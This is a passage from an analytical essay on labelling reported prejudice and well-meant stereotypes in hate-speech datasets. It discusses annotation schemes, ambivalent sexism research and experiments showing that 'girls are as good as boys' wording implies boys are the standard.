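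This taxonomy puts a hateful remark quoted in order to criticise it under H0.b, and one quoted with approval under H1. It is less clear about remarks quoted without comment. The distinction also appears only in the instructions for annotators. The classifier predicts whether a text is hateful and whether it reaches H2, but it has no output for H0.b. If it classifies both correctly, it gives the same output for an insult quoted in criticism and a harmless sentence about women. A platform could use it to avoid removing reports of prejudice, but not to find or count them.

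According to *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (2026), inconsistent definitions make datasets incompatible. Reports of prejudice are a particularly bad case, because the same tweet can be a positive example in one dataset and an acceptable post under another's rules. Before merging datasets, a developer should decide whether reports count as violations and then relabel the first level of each dataset to match.

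### The argument for exempting reports

Chiril and colleagues hold that platforms should moderate sexist messages but not accounts of sexism. The case for this can be set out in four premises:

1. A platform that removes posts for prejudice should remove them for prejudice that the writer expresses.
2. A writer who reports prejudice without endorsing it doesn't express it.
3. Reports of prejudice do good that would be lost if platforms removed them.
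4. Moderators can tell reports from endorsements often enough for the exemption to work.

Therefore platforms should not treat reports of prejudice as violations.

The first two premises are about responsibility. If both are true, removing post B punishes a woman for something her manager did. Chiril and colleagues support the second premise by pointing out that speakers aren't committed to the truth of what they report. They add that a woman who reads a report witnesses sexism, whereas a woman who reads a direct or descriptive post can be its target.

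The third premise is that a platform that removes testimony hides the behaviour its rules are supposed to discourage. Gligorić and colleagues argue that removing counterspeech takes away a chance to correct false claims and risks silencing the people whom harmful language already affects most. Someone who cares only about effects, and not about the writer's commitment, therefore also has a reason to protect reports. But that person would have to drop the exemption if reports did more harm than good, so the harm reports might do also needs examining.

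### Quotation as cover

The obvious objection to the exemption is that people will abuse it. The premises already exclude post F, because its writer endorses the quotation. But a more careful writer can post "Women can't do engineering" in quotation marks every day, attribute it to a different man each time, real or invented, and never add a comment.

A platform could respond by exempting only reports that contain criticism or some other comment, which is one way to read OpenAI's H0.b. This would stop the man who posts daily quotations, but it would also catch post B, whose writer neither condemns her manager nor comments on what he said. She may have thought no comment was necessary. Victims of prejudice would have to add a sentence of disapproval to every account, and those who didn't know the rule would lose their posts.

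Without evidence to the contrary, it seems better to presume that a writer doesn't endorse a remark she attributes to someone else. Evidence of endorsement might be a verb such as "pointed out", an approving emoji or a hashtag that supports the speaker. A history of posting similar remarks about the same group is stronger evidence, but an annotator who judges one post at a time cannot see it. The annotator should therefore be able to mark bare quotations from a suspicious account as undecided and leave them to a moderator who can see the account's history.

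Reports that cite a vague source deserve more suspicion than those that cite a specific one. People often use a phrase like "they say", as in "They say women can't do engineering", to pass on what they believe themselves, and readers have nobody to check it with. If the report begins "My manager told me", others could ask the manager.

### Slurs

Another objection is that some words do harm whoever says them. Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore (2013), in *Slurring Words*, argue that slurs are offensive because they are prohibited, not because of any special content they express. On their view, anyone who utters a slur breaks the prohibition, even when quoting it. This would explain why many people prefer "the N-word" to the word itself even when reporting what somebody else said.

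If Anderson and Lepore are right, the first premise is too narrow, because a platform would have reason to act on certain words even when the writer expresses no prejudice.

Critics doubt that prohibition can explain why slurs offend. Communities usually prohibit a word because it already demeans people, so the explanation seems to reverse cause and effect. In *The Semantics of Racial Epithets*, Christopher Hom (2008) argues instead that a slur's derogatory force is part of its meaning, which draws on racist institutions and the stereotypes that support them. On this view, a speaker can include a slur in some sentences without derogating anyone, for instance when rejecting what it implies about a group. In *Moral and Semantic Innocence*, Hom and Robert May (2013) distinguish derogation from offence, so a quoted slur may upset a reader even though the writer has derogated nobody.

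That separation is useful for moderation even if one is undecided about the theory. Someone who quotes a slur to complain about it has not expressed prejudice, so the label "direct expression" would be wrong. Moderators may still want to spare readers the word, and they can leave the report up while hiding the slur behind a warning or asking for asterisks. A rule against spelling out slurs has a drawback, since some people who were called a slur want others to know exactly what they heard.

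Indirect reports need extra care because they can leave it unclear who chose a slur. Suppose a post reads "He said the ... should go home", with a slur where the dots are. The man may have used the slur, or he may have said "immigrants" and the writer may have substituted the slur. Quotation marks around his words would make it clear that the slur was his.

Anderson and Lepore's argument is about prohibited words, so the objection applies only to reports that contain them. Most of the reports discussed here contain a stereotype in ordinary vocabulary, such as "women can't do engineering", and the debate about slurs gives no reason to remove them.

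### Whether reports spread stereotypes

Reports might also do harm by making prejudice seem normal. In *Condoning Stereotyping?* (2015), Michelle Duguid and Melissa Thomas-Hunt tested a version of this idea. In the first four of the paper's six experiments, participants who read that stereotyping is very common then expressed more stereotypes than those who read that it is rare. In one of the four, a third group read no message and also expressed fewer stereotypes than those who read that stereotyping is common.

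In the fifth experiment, working professionals assessed a person who had gone against a stereotype. Participants who had read that stereotyping is common were less willing to work with the person than those who had read other messages or none. Adam Grant and Sheryl Sandberg (2014), in *When Talking About Bias Backfires*, describe the case as a job interview in which the candidate asked for more pay and an unusual bonus. When the candidate was a woman, managers who had read that stereotyping is common were 28% less interested in hiring her and found her 27% less likeable. These percentages are differences in ratings, not shares of managers. In the sixth experiment, which used a competitive task, participants who had read that stereotyping is common treated their opponents more in line with stereotypes.

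The effect appeared across several tasks, which counts in its favour. But the same two researchers ran all six experiments, so the experiments are not independent replications.

These experiments also differ from post B. Their participants read a general statement about how common stereotyping is, whereas B describes one manager. A campaign such as #balancetonporc would be a closer match, because its thousands of testimonies together suggest that sexism is everywhere. But the people who post them also make clear that they object to sexism, which could matter a great deal. Duguid and Thomas-Hunt told some participants instead that most people try to resist their stereotypes. Professionals who read this message were more willing to work with the person who had gone against the stereotype than those who read only that stereotyping is common. A stream of angry testimonies might resemble either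 message, and the experiments didn't test the effect of such testimonies.

Even if testimony did make stereotyping seem more normal, removing it would be an odd remedy, because the same reasoning would also justify removing news about discrimination and published statistics on prejudice, including Duguid and Thomas-Hunt's own findings. The result is more useful to people who run campaigns, who should say that many people oppose stereotyping, not only that it is widespread. It also gives platforms a reason to keep condemnation and counterspeech visible beside the remarks they answer.

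The first three premises therefore hold well for testimony, news and condemnation. They are weaker for neutral relaying, which has less obvious benefits and makes it easier for people to hide their agreement with what they quote. How far the fourth premise holds depends on the annotators and their instructions. Trained French annotators agreed strongly when they used the full set of labels, but Höfels and colleagues found that some Romanian annotators had labelled reports as direct or descriptive sexism.

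### Labelling posts B, E and F

Post B is reported prejudice, most likely testimony. Its writer attributes the claim to a specific person, uses a verb that doesn't imply agreement and adds nothing in support. Under the French scheme, it is sexist content of the reporting kind and should stay up. In EXIST, it is sexist at the first level and "reported" at the second. In OpenAI's taxonomy, it probably belongs in H0.b, if describing a manager's remark counts as providing commentary on it. All of these labels could change if the writer went on to endorse the claim, as in "My manager told me women can't do engineering. Finally, someone honest", which is a direct expression of prejudice.

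Post E, "My manager says women are too kind for engineering", has the same structure but is easier to misread. "Says" doesn't show whether the manager was talking to the writer, so E could be testimony or neutral relaying. The remark also sounds like a compliment. An annotator using the French scheme has to recognise the content as sexist before choosing "reporting", and one who doesn't will choose "non-sexist". The same may happen at the first level of EXIST. The French moderation rule leaves E up under either label, but if E is labelled "non-sexist", the data contain no record of the stereotype. Annotators can avoid this by deciding separately who is committed to the claim and what kind of claim it is. In E, the manager is committed to the claim, which is, or at least sounds like, a well-meant stereotype.

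Post F looks the most like a report of the three posts, with its quotation marks and the words "just quoting". But it is "direct" under EXIST's definitions, because the writer intends to agree with the quoted man. In OpenAI's taxonomy, "he has a point" counts as support for a hateful statement if the annotator regards the statement as hateful. The French guidelines could lead an annotator either way. They list quotation as a clue for "reporting", but their explanation of the label assumes a speaker who is not committed to the reported content. The explanation should take precedence, and the guidelines should add a sentence telling annotators to label a post as the writer's own statement if the writer agrees with the quotation.

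## Well-meaning statements that restate a stereotype

A benevolent stereotype is a kindly meant statement that restates a stereotype or takes one for granted. Post C, "Women bring a gentleness to engineering that men lack", is a typical example. Although it praises women and post A disparages them, both writers are equally committed to a claim about women, and "How do you know?" is a fair reply to either.

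### Three kinds of benevolent stereotype

A favourable generalisation credits a whole group with a good trait, as Post C does with women. *Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020), a study of patronising language in news stories, gives the example "refugees are wonderful people". The trait is good, but the claim still covers millions of people who have little in common.

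A writer shows condescending concern by offering a group pity, protection, help or advice on the assumption that its members can't manage by themselves. An invented example is "We shouldn't ask women to work on site, it's too rough for them." Concern about a real obstacle is different. "The lift is broken, so wheelchair users can't reach the exam hall" describes a problem with the building, not a trait of disabled people.

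In a loaded defence, the writer defends a group or declares it equal in words that depend on the stereotype. Post D, "Girls are just as good at maths as boys", is a mild case. It makes boys the standard that girls have to meet, but it can't presuppose that girls are worse at maths, because its writer denies that. "Boys are just as good at maths as girls" sounds odd to anyone who knows the stereotype, because few people have doubted boys' ability. "Girls and boys are equally good at maths" makes the same claim without making either group the standard.

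Other wordings go further than D. "Even girls can do maths" presupposes that girls are among the people least likely to manage it, and turning the sentence into a question keeps that assumption. "Smart for a girl" praises someone by a lower standard for girls.

### Hostile and benevolent sexism

Allport saw prejudice as an antipathy, but *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (Glick and Fiske, 1996) proposed that sexism has two components. Hostile sexism is antipathy towards women. Benevolent sexism feels positive to the person who holds it but treats women as weaker or as suited to fewer roles.

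*Beyond Prejudice as Simple Antipathy* (Glick, Fiske and colleagues, 2000) explains why hostile and benevolent sexism would develop together. Men have more power than women in most societies, and powerful groups tend to adopt beliefs that justify their position. Some of these beliefs are hostile, especially towards women who challenge men's authority. But men also depend on women for children, domestic work and intimacy, which encourages affection and a wish to protect them. Benevolent sexism rewards women who keep to traditional roles, while hostile sexism punishes those who don't.

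The benevolent side has three parts:

| Component | Belief | Statement in the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Protective paternalism | Men should look after women | "Women should be cherished and protected by men" |
| Complementary gender differentiation | Women have good traits that men lack | "Many women have a quality of purity that few men possess" |
| Heterosexual intimacy | A man needs a woman's love | "Every man ought to have a woman whom he adores" |

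The inventory is a questionnaire of 22 statements, half hostile and half benevolent. People rate their agreement with each from 0 to 5, and researchers average the ratings for each half separately.

Glick and colleagues gave the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, which measures hostile and benevolent sexism, to more than 15,000 people in 19 countries. In some of the countries, they also asked participants to list traits they associated with women and rate how good or bad each trait was. Hostile scores predicted unfavourable traits and benevolent scores predicted favourable ones, which supports the claim that benevolent sexism is positive in tone. Countries with higher average hostile scores also had higher average benevolent scores, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.9. Earlier research suggests that individuals who score high on both keep the attitudes apart by sorting women into types, for instance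 by admiring homemakers and resenting career women. Most of the samples were not representative, and in 11 of the countries all participants were students.

The theory fits some benevolent stereotypes better than others. Complementary gender differentiation matches favourable generalisations such as C, and protective paternalism matches condescending concern. But none of the 11 benevolent statements resembles D, so an annotation scheme that copies the theory has no obvious place for loaded defences like it.

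The inventory measures a person's attitudes across many answers. Someone who agrees that a sinking ship's crew should rescue women first may reject the other ten benevolent statements. Annotators may be justified in labelling one kind-sounding sentence, but that sentence is poor evidence of what the writer thinks of women in general.

### Warmth and competence

A more general model explains how people can praise and demean a group at once. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), argue that people who meet a stranger or another group want to know two things: whether the others mean well, and whether they are able to act on their intentions. The answers are judgements of warmth and competence. Because these are separate judgements, a group can rank high on one and low on the other. Each combination goes with a typical emotion:

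| | Seen as less competent | Seen as competent |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen as warm** | Pity (older people, disabled people, housewives) | Admiration (one's own group, close allies) |
| **Seen as cold** | Contempt (welfare recipients) | Envy (Asians, Jews, rich people) |

The examples are American stereotypes, not facts about the groups. Fiske and colleagues predicted that people would see high-status groups as competent and competing groups as cold. They tested these predictions by asking nine varied samples of people to rate different groups. Many of the stereotypes were mixed.

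The model may explain why mixed stereotypes are so stable. If people regard a group as kind but incapable, its low position looks natural, and the praise gives its members a reason to accept that position. People who regard a group as capable but cold can explain its success and still resent the group. They need not feel a contradiction in either case, since the favorable and unfavorable beliefs are compatible.

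Post E, "My manager says women are too kind for engineering", contains the whole pattern, because the manager gives women's warmth as the reason for excluding them from a skilled job. Post C contains only the praise, and its writer may think highly of women's technical ability. The model describes stereotypes that a society shares, so it isn't evidence that a particular person who praises a group's warmth doubts the group's competence.

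A statement can credit a group with a favourable trait without being benevolent. "Jews are clever with money" attributes competence, but antisemites use the same idea to support economic conspiracy theories. Annotators should therefore check whether the writer presents the trait as welcome or threatening.

### Groups other than women

Researchers have applied versions of this idea to several other groups, some more thoroughly than others. In *The ambivalence toward men inventory*, Glick and Fiske also divided women's attitudes towards men into hostile and benevolent types.

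Fiske and colleagues draw on earlier research on "ambivalent racism", which found that some white Americans believed Black people were lazy but also pitied them for their disadvantages and thought they deserved help. Defenders of slavery and of European colonialism had similarly described the people they ruled as warm, simple and in need of guidance. The American stereotype of Asians as a "model minority" reverses this pattern, combining respect for their ability with dislike of their supposed coldness. A separate questionnaire measures this prejudice.

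The same mixture has appeared in language models that label text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared the ratings that 19 models gave to people with different names in otherwise identical texts. The models tended to rate people with Asian names higher on cognitive traits than people with white-sounding names, but lower on agency, which roughly means taking charge. Researchers increasingly use models as annotators, so the labels in a dataset of stereotypes can themselves reflect stereotypes.

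Stereotypes of older and disabled people fit the pitying combination well. People commonly see older people as kind but less able, and disabled people as likeable but dependent. The model also covers speakers of non-standard dialects. Listeners in Britain, for example, tend to judge people with a Scottish accent as friendly but less competent.

Religion is the hardest case to assess. The model's main religious example is Jews, whose stereotype is envious rather than protective, so the model is of little use for kind-sounding statements about groups such as Muslims or Hindus. A team labelling these statements can borrow the definitions used for women, but it should collect its own examples because the same phrases may not recur.

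### Benevolent sexism in labelled data

In *When does a Compliment become Sexist?*, Jha and Mamidi (2017) created an early dataset with a separate class for benevolent sexism. They searched Twitter for phrases such as "as good as a man", "smart for a girl" and "love of a woman", and for hashtags such as #womensday. They collected 95,292 tweets and selected by hand those that fitted one of the three components in Glick and Fiske's theory. They took their other two classes from an older hate speech dataset, renaming its "sexist" tweets "hostile" and its remaining non-racist tweets "others".

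| Class | Different tweets | With retweets counted |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 712 | 7,205 |
| Hostile | 2,254 | 3,378 |
| Others | 7,129 | 11,559 |

Jha and Mamidi acknowledge that their search phrases probably missed many forms of benevolent sexism. Post C contains none of the phrases they list, so a search for those would not have found it. They also did not sort the older tweets again after the renaming, so any benevolent tweet among them now counts as hostile or as not sexist.

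The counts also don't measure how common benevolent sexism is. Guest, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) note in *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* that hostile sexism was more than three times as common as the benevolent form in these data. That is true of the unique tweets, but the ratio depends on how many tweets each search returned. Counting retweets, each benevolent tweet appears about ten times on average and each hostile one 1.5 times. Jha and Mamidi attribute this difference to benevolent sexism seeming harmless or even romantic. They may be right, but the classes came from different collections, and a few popular tweets about Women's Day could have a large effect.

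Some of their examples also fit the theory badly. "It's so good that I thought your brother wrote it!" appears under complementary gender differentiation, the belief that women have good traits that men lack, but the speaker credits the brother with the talent. The remark is closer to "smart for a girl", which suggests that annotators need a category for praise that depends on low expectations.

Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, describe EDOS, a dataset of 20,000 comments from Reddit and from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Trained annotators, all women, labelled 4,854 of the comments as sexist and sorted them into 11 narrow classes. Three of these matter here, and all belong to a broader category called "animosity":

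- **Backhanded gendered compliments** seem to praise women but belittle them. The example is "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished". The class has 91 comments.
- **Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice** covers patronising advice to women about things they know better than the adviser. It has 68 comments.
- **Immutable gender differences and gender stereotypes** covers claims that men and women differ by nature. It has 596 comments.

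The first two classes make up about 3% of the sexist comments. This share probably understates how common such comments are elsewhere, because half of the data came from Gab and the other half from Reddit communities that Kirk and colleagues chose as likely to contain sexism. Compliments to women are presumably rarer there than on a workplace network. The class for gender differences may also include favourable generalisations, since it doesn't separate them from unfavourable ones.

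Guest and colleagues chose not to include a benevolent class. Their Reddit dataset classifies subtle control of women, as in "I would never let my girlfriend do that", as misogynistic treatment, and language that treats women like children as derogation. This avoids debates about whether a remark was kind. But these categories cover only remarks that restrict or belittle women, so an annotator would have little reason to flag post C.

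A scheme must also allow for texts that are both hostile and benevolent. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) used independent labels for the two, so a speech could receive either, both or neither. Two annotators read 300 speeches that mentioned women and voting. They found benevolent sexism in 54 speeches and hostile sexism in 28, and 16 of these speeches contained both. Allowing only one label per speech would have lost information about nearly a third of the benevolent speeches. The problem is probably smaller for social media posts, which are much shorter than the typical speech of almost 900 words, but even a short post can praise mothers and sneer at career women.

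### Patronising language and stereotypes about migrants

For groups other than women, the closest equivalent is research on patronising and condescending language. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues collected 10,637 paragraphs from news stories in 20 English-speaking countries. They searched for ten keywords, including "disabled", "homeless", "refugee" and "women", and found patronising language in 995 paragraphs. Their seven categories fall into three groups:

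- In "the saviour", the writer's community rescues a weaker one, or offers a simple gesture as the answer to a deep problem.
- In "the expert", the writer makes assumptions about a community or tells its members what is good for them.
- In "the poet", the writer uses flowery language to arouse pity, or presents hardship as something beautiful.

The examples include all three kinds of benevolent stereotype. "If the economy fills with women, it will develop beautifully" is a favourable generalisation. A reference to "elderly or disabled people who are simply unable to evacuate" expresses condescending concern. "They also have the right to love" resembles a loaded defence, because "also" suggests that someone might have thought otherwise. The researchers class it under unequal power because the writer grants a right they had no authority to grant.

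Concern is much more common than praise in these stories. Annotators marked 600 patronising passages in the paragraphs about homeless people, and only six of them praised people for their hardship. Of the 250 in paragraphs about disabled people, 12 did. The dataset has about as many paragraphs with "immigrant" as with "homeless", but annotators marked only 102 patronising passages in the "immigrant" paragraphs. News writers may pity immigrants less often, or they may more often write about them as a threat.

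Pérez-Almendros and colleagues defined patronising language to exclude openly hostile text, because patronising writers hide their sense of superiority behind friendliness. This gives annotators a simple rule but prevents them from recording that a text is both patronising and hostile, as the parliamentary speeches are.

Similar work exists in Chinese. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos, 2026) describes a corpus from the platforms Weibo and Zhihu whose labels include the strength of the condescension. *CPCLDETECTOR* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds 103,000 viewer comments to a dataset of Chinese videos, because models missed some patronising videos without them.

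Another approach is to label the stereotype without asking whether the writer is hostile. *Stereohoax* (Schmeisser-Nieto, Cignarella and colleagues, 2024) does this for 17,814 French, Italian and Spanish tweets from conversations about false stories involving immigrants. The paper defines a stereotype as linking a group with a "negative or positive" feature. Annotators first decide whether a tweet contains a stereotype, then record whether it is implicit, whether it depends on earlier tweets and how it discredits immigrants.

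That last label shows how hard it is to fit well-meaning statements into a scheme designed for hostile ones. All six options are forms of discredit, such as portraying immigrants as criminal, domineering or incompetent. "Migrants are the hardest workers I know" contains a stereotype under the definition but matches none of the options. The researchers say that favourable stereotypes are unusual in their data because the conversations started from hoaxes, so the gap probably affected few tweets. It would matter more if someone applied the scheme to charity appeals. The scheme does cover pity, since its category for distorted emotions includes the tweet "We must pity them, they are depressed and in difficulty, let's help them immediately".

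*How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (Gunturi, Mun and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. The researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find 3,600 Reddit posts containing racial stereotypes, including the model minority idea. The labels give the group and the topic, such as intelligence or crime, but not whether the stereotype is favourable. Praise for Asian students and contempt for another group's schooling could both be labelled "intelligence".

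### Pride, statistics, compliments and sarcasm

People often make favourable generalisations about their own group. "We women are just more caring" makes the same claim as a man's "Women are just more caring", so it is still a stereotype. In the 19-country study, women were much more willing to accept benevolent sexism than hostile sexism. Other statements of pride contain no stereotype. "Proud to be a deaf engineer", for example, attributes no trait to deaf people. Annotators should label what the writer claims about the group and, if the post reveals it, note that the writer is a member. Often they won't know whether the writer is a member. Gunturi and colleagues also studied 1,312 comments in which people told a story to challenge a racial stereotype, and in 53% of them the writer did not disclose a connection to any group.

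A statistical claim is not a stereotype if it only reports a difference between averages. "Women in this country live four years longer than men on average" is consistent with some men outliving their wives. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues likewise count a generalisation as patronising only if the writer gives no valid source, such as a survey. The non-stereotype examples in *StereoDetect* (2025), a dataset for detecting stereotypes, include factual sentences that don't overgeneralise.

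But citing a source doesn't justify a claim that goes beyond it. The Italian tweet that begins "Istat confirms" cites an official body and still insults all migrants. Annotators can check whether the writer has moved from "on average" to "all", or from reporting a measured difference to attributing it to the group's nature. They should check tentative wording in the same way, because Kirk and colleagues found that their annotators sometimes missed stereotypes phrased as speculation.

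Compliments to an individual are usually harmless. "Priya is a patient manager" describes only Priya. Adding "as women are" makes it a stereotype, and adding "for a woman" makes it a loaded compliment. Jha and Mamidi mention people who praised the swimmer Katie Ledecky by saying she "swims like a man", which implies that women normally swim worse.

Some compliments hint at a group without naming it. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the sentence "Rajeev will fix it, he's an excellent electrical engineer." A reader may connect this with a stereotype about Indian engineers, but a colleague would also say it about a good engineer called Rajeev. The paper uses two scores for the strength of a stereotype. On one, this sentence gets 0.328, far less than the 0.626 for "Ben's mom said no because Jeremy is black". On the other, both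 sentences get 0.514. It seems best not to label such praise unless the writer connects it to the group, because annotators would otherwise flag praise for Rajeev but not identical praise for Robert.

Sarcastic praise, such as "Lovely, gentle creatures, women" posted above a video of a fight, is hostile rather than benevolent. Sarcasm can be hard to recognise. The tweet about pitying immigrants, for example, could be sincere or a sneer at people who help them. Voice and gesture help with videos but can also complicate the decision. Annotators of *MuSeD* (2025), a collection of 400 Spanish videos, reported that speakers' words and non-verbal behaviour sometimes contradicted each other.

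### Why good intentions can't be the only test

The definition of a benevolent stereotype refers to what the writer means, but annotators see only the text. Kirk and colleagues avoided categories based on the speaker's motive because motives are hard to judge, especially without context. A man who tells women not to walk home alone may be worried about them or want to control where they go, and he could use the same words in either case.

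Intention would be a poor sole test for stereotypes even if annotators could know it. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues observe that patronising writers generally mean well and are often unaware of how they sound, so if good intentions cleared a post, almost everything in this category would count as free of stereotypes. Khursheed and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify 6,531 parliamentary speeches and similarly found sexism, most of it benevolent, in 21% of those that supported women's political rights. The true share is probably higher, because the model missed about half of the sexist speeches that human annotators had identified in the sample.

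A cheerful tone can't replace intention as the test, because the mood of a text may differ from the speaker's attitude towards the group. Jha and Mamidi's software rated 83% of their benevolent tweets as positive. When Khursheed and colleagues ran a different sentiment classifier on the sexist speeches, it rated 77% of the benevolent ones as negative. These results are less contradictory than they look, because Jha and Mamidi had searched for compliments and required a positive attitude, so they were bound to find positive tweets. The parliamentary classifier judged whole speeches, and a speaker can describe women as pure in a speech that mostly attacks an opponent.

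A better procedure is for annotators to first ask whether the writer states or assumes that members of a group share a trait, whatever the motive. If so, they then ask whether an ordinary reader would take the wording as kind to the group. Because the second question depends on apparent intention, annotators will sometimes misjudge the writer. But that mistake only changes whether the post is labelled benevolent or hostile, and it is still recorded as containing a stereotype.

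### Posts C and D

Post C passes both steps easily. It attributes gentleness to women as a group, denies it to men and presents it as a contribution to engineering. It would count as benevolent sexism under Jha and Mamidi's criteria. In EDOS it could count as a claim about natural differences or as a backhanded compliment, depending on whether the annotator thinks it belittles women.

The right label for post D, by contrast, depends on context. Guest and colleagues have a category for counterspeech, which they treat as non-misogynistic, and D belongs there if it answers someone who said that girls can't do maths. In that case the other person raised the comparison, and the writer of D was right to address it. If D appears on its own, say on a school poster, the writer has introduced the comparison and chosen boys as the standard. Annotators could mark this second use as a loaded defence,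 with a note that it is mild. They should not give it the same label as "Even girls can do maths", and if a scheme cannot record that difference, it would be better to leave D unlabelled.

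## Whether a well-meant stereotype reinforces prejudice

The writer of post C admires women, and the writer of post D is on the girls' side. Several psychologists have argued that such statements help to keep prejudice alive anyway. Their case comes down to four premises:

1. Kind wording can lead people to infer that two groups differ by nature.
2. People who accept a favourable difference between groups become more willing to accept unfavourable ones.
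3. Well-meant stereotypes harm the people they describe.
4. People challenge well-meant stereotypes less than hostile ones.

Therefore well-meant stereotypes reinforce prejudice, and they do so largely unopposed.

If the first two premises are true, a kind remark could make its readers more prejudiced. Separately, it could harm the people it describes, for example by upsetting a woman or distracting her in an exam, without changing anyone's opinion of women. Leaving the remark unchallenged matters only if it does some harm.

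### The order of a comparison

People are more likely to say that zebras are like horses than that horses are like zebras, because horses are more familiar and so make a better standard of comparison. Listeners can also infer status from the wording, so someone who hears "Zum is like Gax" tends to assume that Gax is more typical or important, even without knowing what either word means.

*Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math* (Chestnut and Markman, 2018) applied this idea to sentences like post D, "Girls are just as good at maths as boys", which makes boys the standard. In a comparison of ability, the obvious standard is whoever is known for being good at the task, and people tend to explain skill by talent more than by effort. A reader may therefore conclude that boys have a gift for maths and that girls get the same results by working harder. D doesn't rule this out, because people with unequal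 talent can get equal results.

To test the prediction, Chestnut and Markman recruited 640 American adults online and divided them into five groups of 128. Four groups read a short summary of real research that had found no difference between girls' and boys' maths test scores among about seven million pupils. The summaries differed only in how they worded three statements of equality. Participants then said either which gender is naturally more skilled at maths or which has to work harder to be good at it. The fifth group did the same without reading a summary.

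| Wording in the summary | Share who credited boys with more natural skill or less need for effort |
|---|---|
| No summary | 67% |
| "Girls do as well as boys" | 71% |
| "Boys do as well as girls" | 32% |
| "Girls and boys do equally well" | 52% |
| "Boys and girls do equally well" | 53% |

Participants had to choose one gender, so people with no preference should split about evenly, as the last two groups did. Swapping girls and boys in the comparison moved the answers by 39 percentage points.

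Stanford News (2018) reported that the well-meant sentence can "backfire", a word that Chestnut and Markman also use. The adult data support a narrower claim, that D's wording stopped adults from learning anything from the research. People who read about seven million pupils in that wording answered much like people who had read nothing. The gap between 67% and 71% is small enough to be chance, so there is no good evidence that the wording made adults more likely to favour boys.

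Participants didn't hold the stereotype firmly to begin with. Chestnut and Markman also asked them how confident they were and combined the two answers on a scale from -100 (certain that girls have the advantage) to 100 (certain that boys do). The group with no summary averaged about 14. This may explain why "boys do as well as girls" reversed the usual answer instead of just weakening it.

A second experiment, with another 640 adults, tested verbal ability, which people associate with girls. Without a summary, 80% of participants thought girls had the advantage. After reading "boys' verbal ability is as good as girls'", 86% did, but only 62% did when the order of boys and girls was reversed. The effect therefore depends on word order and is not limited to girls or to maths.

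These results support rewording D as "Girls and boys are equally good at maths", and the order of the genders makes no difference. "Boys are just as good at maths as girls" is worse because it replaces an advantage for boys with one for girls.

### Who draws the inference

Chestnut and Markman acknowledge that participants may have reported what they thought the summary's author believed, even though the question asked for their own view. This matters because readers can detect a writer's assumption without adopting it.

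In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how readers arrive at the inference. They analysed data from 1,593 people in two preregistered experiments, whose methods and planned analysis they had published in advance. In the first experiment, 597 adults read the maths summary in one of the two orders, chose a gender and then copied out the part of the text that had influenced them most.

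Among the 29% who cited none of the comparisons, 77% chose boys after "girls do as well as boys", against 35% after the reverse. Among the 71% who cited one, the figures were 51% and 29%. If both kinds of reader were equally common in the two conditions, word order moved answers across the whole sample by about 28 points. This effect, found by a separate research team, is smaller than in 2018 but still large.

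Holmes and colleagues also tested how well people pick up such hints. Participants read about a journalist who privately believes that one invented people, the Arigans, are better runners than another, the Balurians. They then chose which of two sentences the journalist would be more likely to write. Participants who did well on these questions were more likely to judge the standard group better at maths in the main task. People therefore seem to draw the inference because they read attentively for what a writer implies, rather than because they read carelessly.

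Readers can also notice the implication and reject it. In the second experiment, some comparisons involved groups with no reputation for maths, such as people from Montana and Wyoming. Readers who cited those sentences were just as affected by word order as readers who didn't. They resisted only when the sentence invoked a stereotype they might already object to. A post like D will therefore affect some audiences more than others, and may have little effect on readers alert to sexism.

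The effect also occurs with religion. Holmes and colleagues cite their earlier work on the sentence "Christians are just as likely as Muslims to commit terrorist acts", in which the order of the groups also mattered. A well-meaning writer who uses it to defend Muslims makes them the standard against which other groups are compared for terrorism.

### Teaching children a new stereotype

Adults already know the stereotype about girls and maths, so the experiments with them can't show whether D's wording could create a stereotype. *Just as good* (2021), by Chestnut, Zhang and Markman, avoids this problem by using invented abilities and ones with no strong link to either gender. Its 288 adult participants read sentences such as "Girls are as good as boys at trewting" and inferred that boys were naturally better at the ability. When the order was reversed, they inferred that girls were naturally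 better.

The researchers then tested 337 children aged 7 to 11. *Saying that girls are "just as good" as boys at maths* (Young, 2021) describes how puppets told the children about boys and girls on another planet who could whistle, hop on one foot, do handstands or snap their fingers. When the puppets said one gender was "as good as" the other, the children also tended to think that the gender named second was naturally better. When the puppets said boys and girls were "equally good", neither the children nor the adults in the corresponding condition favoured either gender.

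Qian, Goldin-Meadow and Bian (2025), in *Gesture counteracts gender stereotypes conveyed through subtle linguistic cues*, repeated the finding in two preregistered studies with 320 children aged 8 to 11. The children watched an actress say a sentence like "Girls are as good as boys at yuzzing". When she kept her hands still, they credited the standard group (here, boys) with more natural ability in 61% of trials (chance was 50%). When she held both palms at the same height, the figure was 45%, not reliably different from chance. In the second study, the figure rose to 72% when she held one hand higher for the standard group. Annotators who label videos from a transcript would miss these gestures.

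These experiments give the best evidence that a kind comparison can teach a stereotype, but the stereotype was easy to teach. The children had never heard of yuzzing, so the comparison was their only information about who was good at it, whereas most readers of a post about maths have years of experience to weigh against one sentence.

### Generic statements

Post C, "Women bring a gentleness to engineering that men lack", is what linguists call a generic statement. Such statements attribute something to a kind of thing without saying how many members it applies to, and exceptions don't refute them. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds true even though very few mosquitoes carry it. Naming a brusque woman engineer therefore doesn't show that C is false, and its writer can call her an exception.

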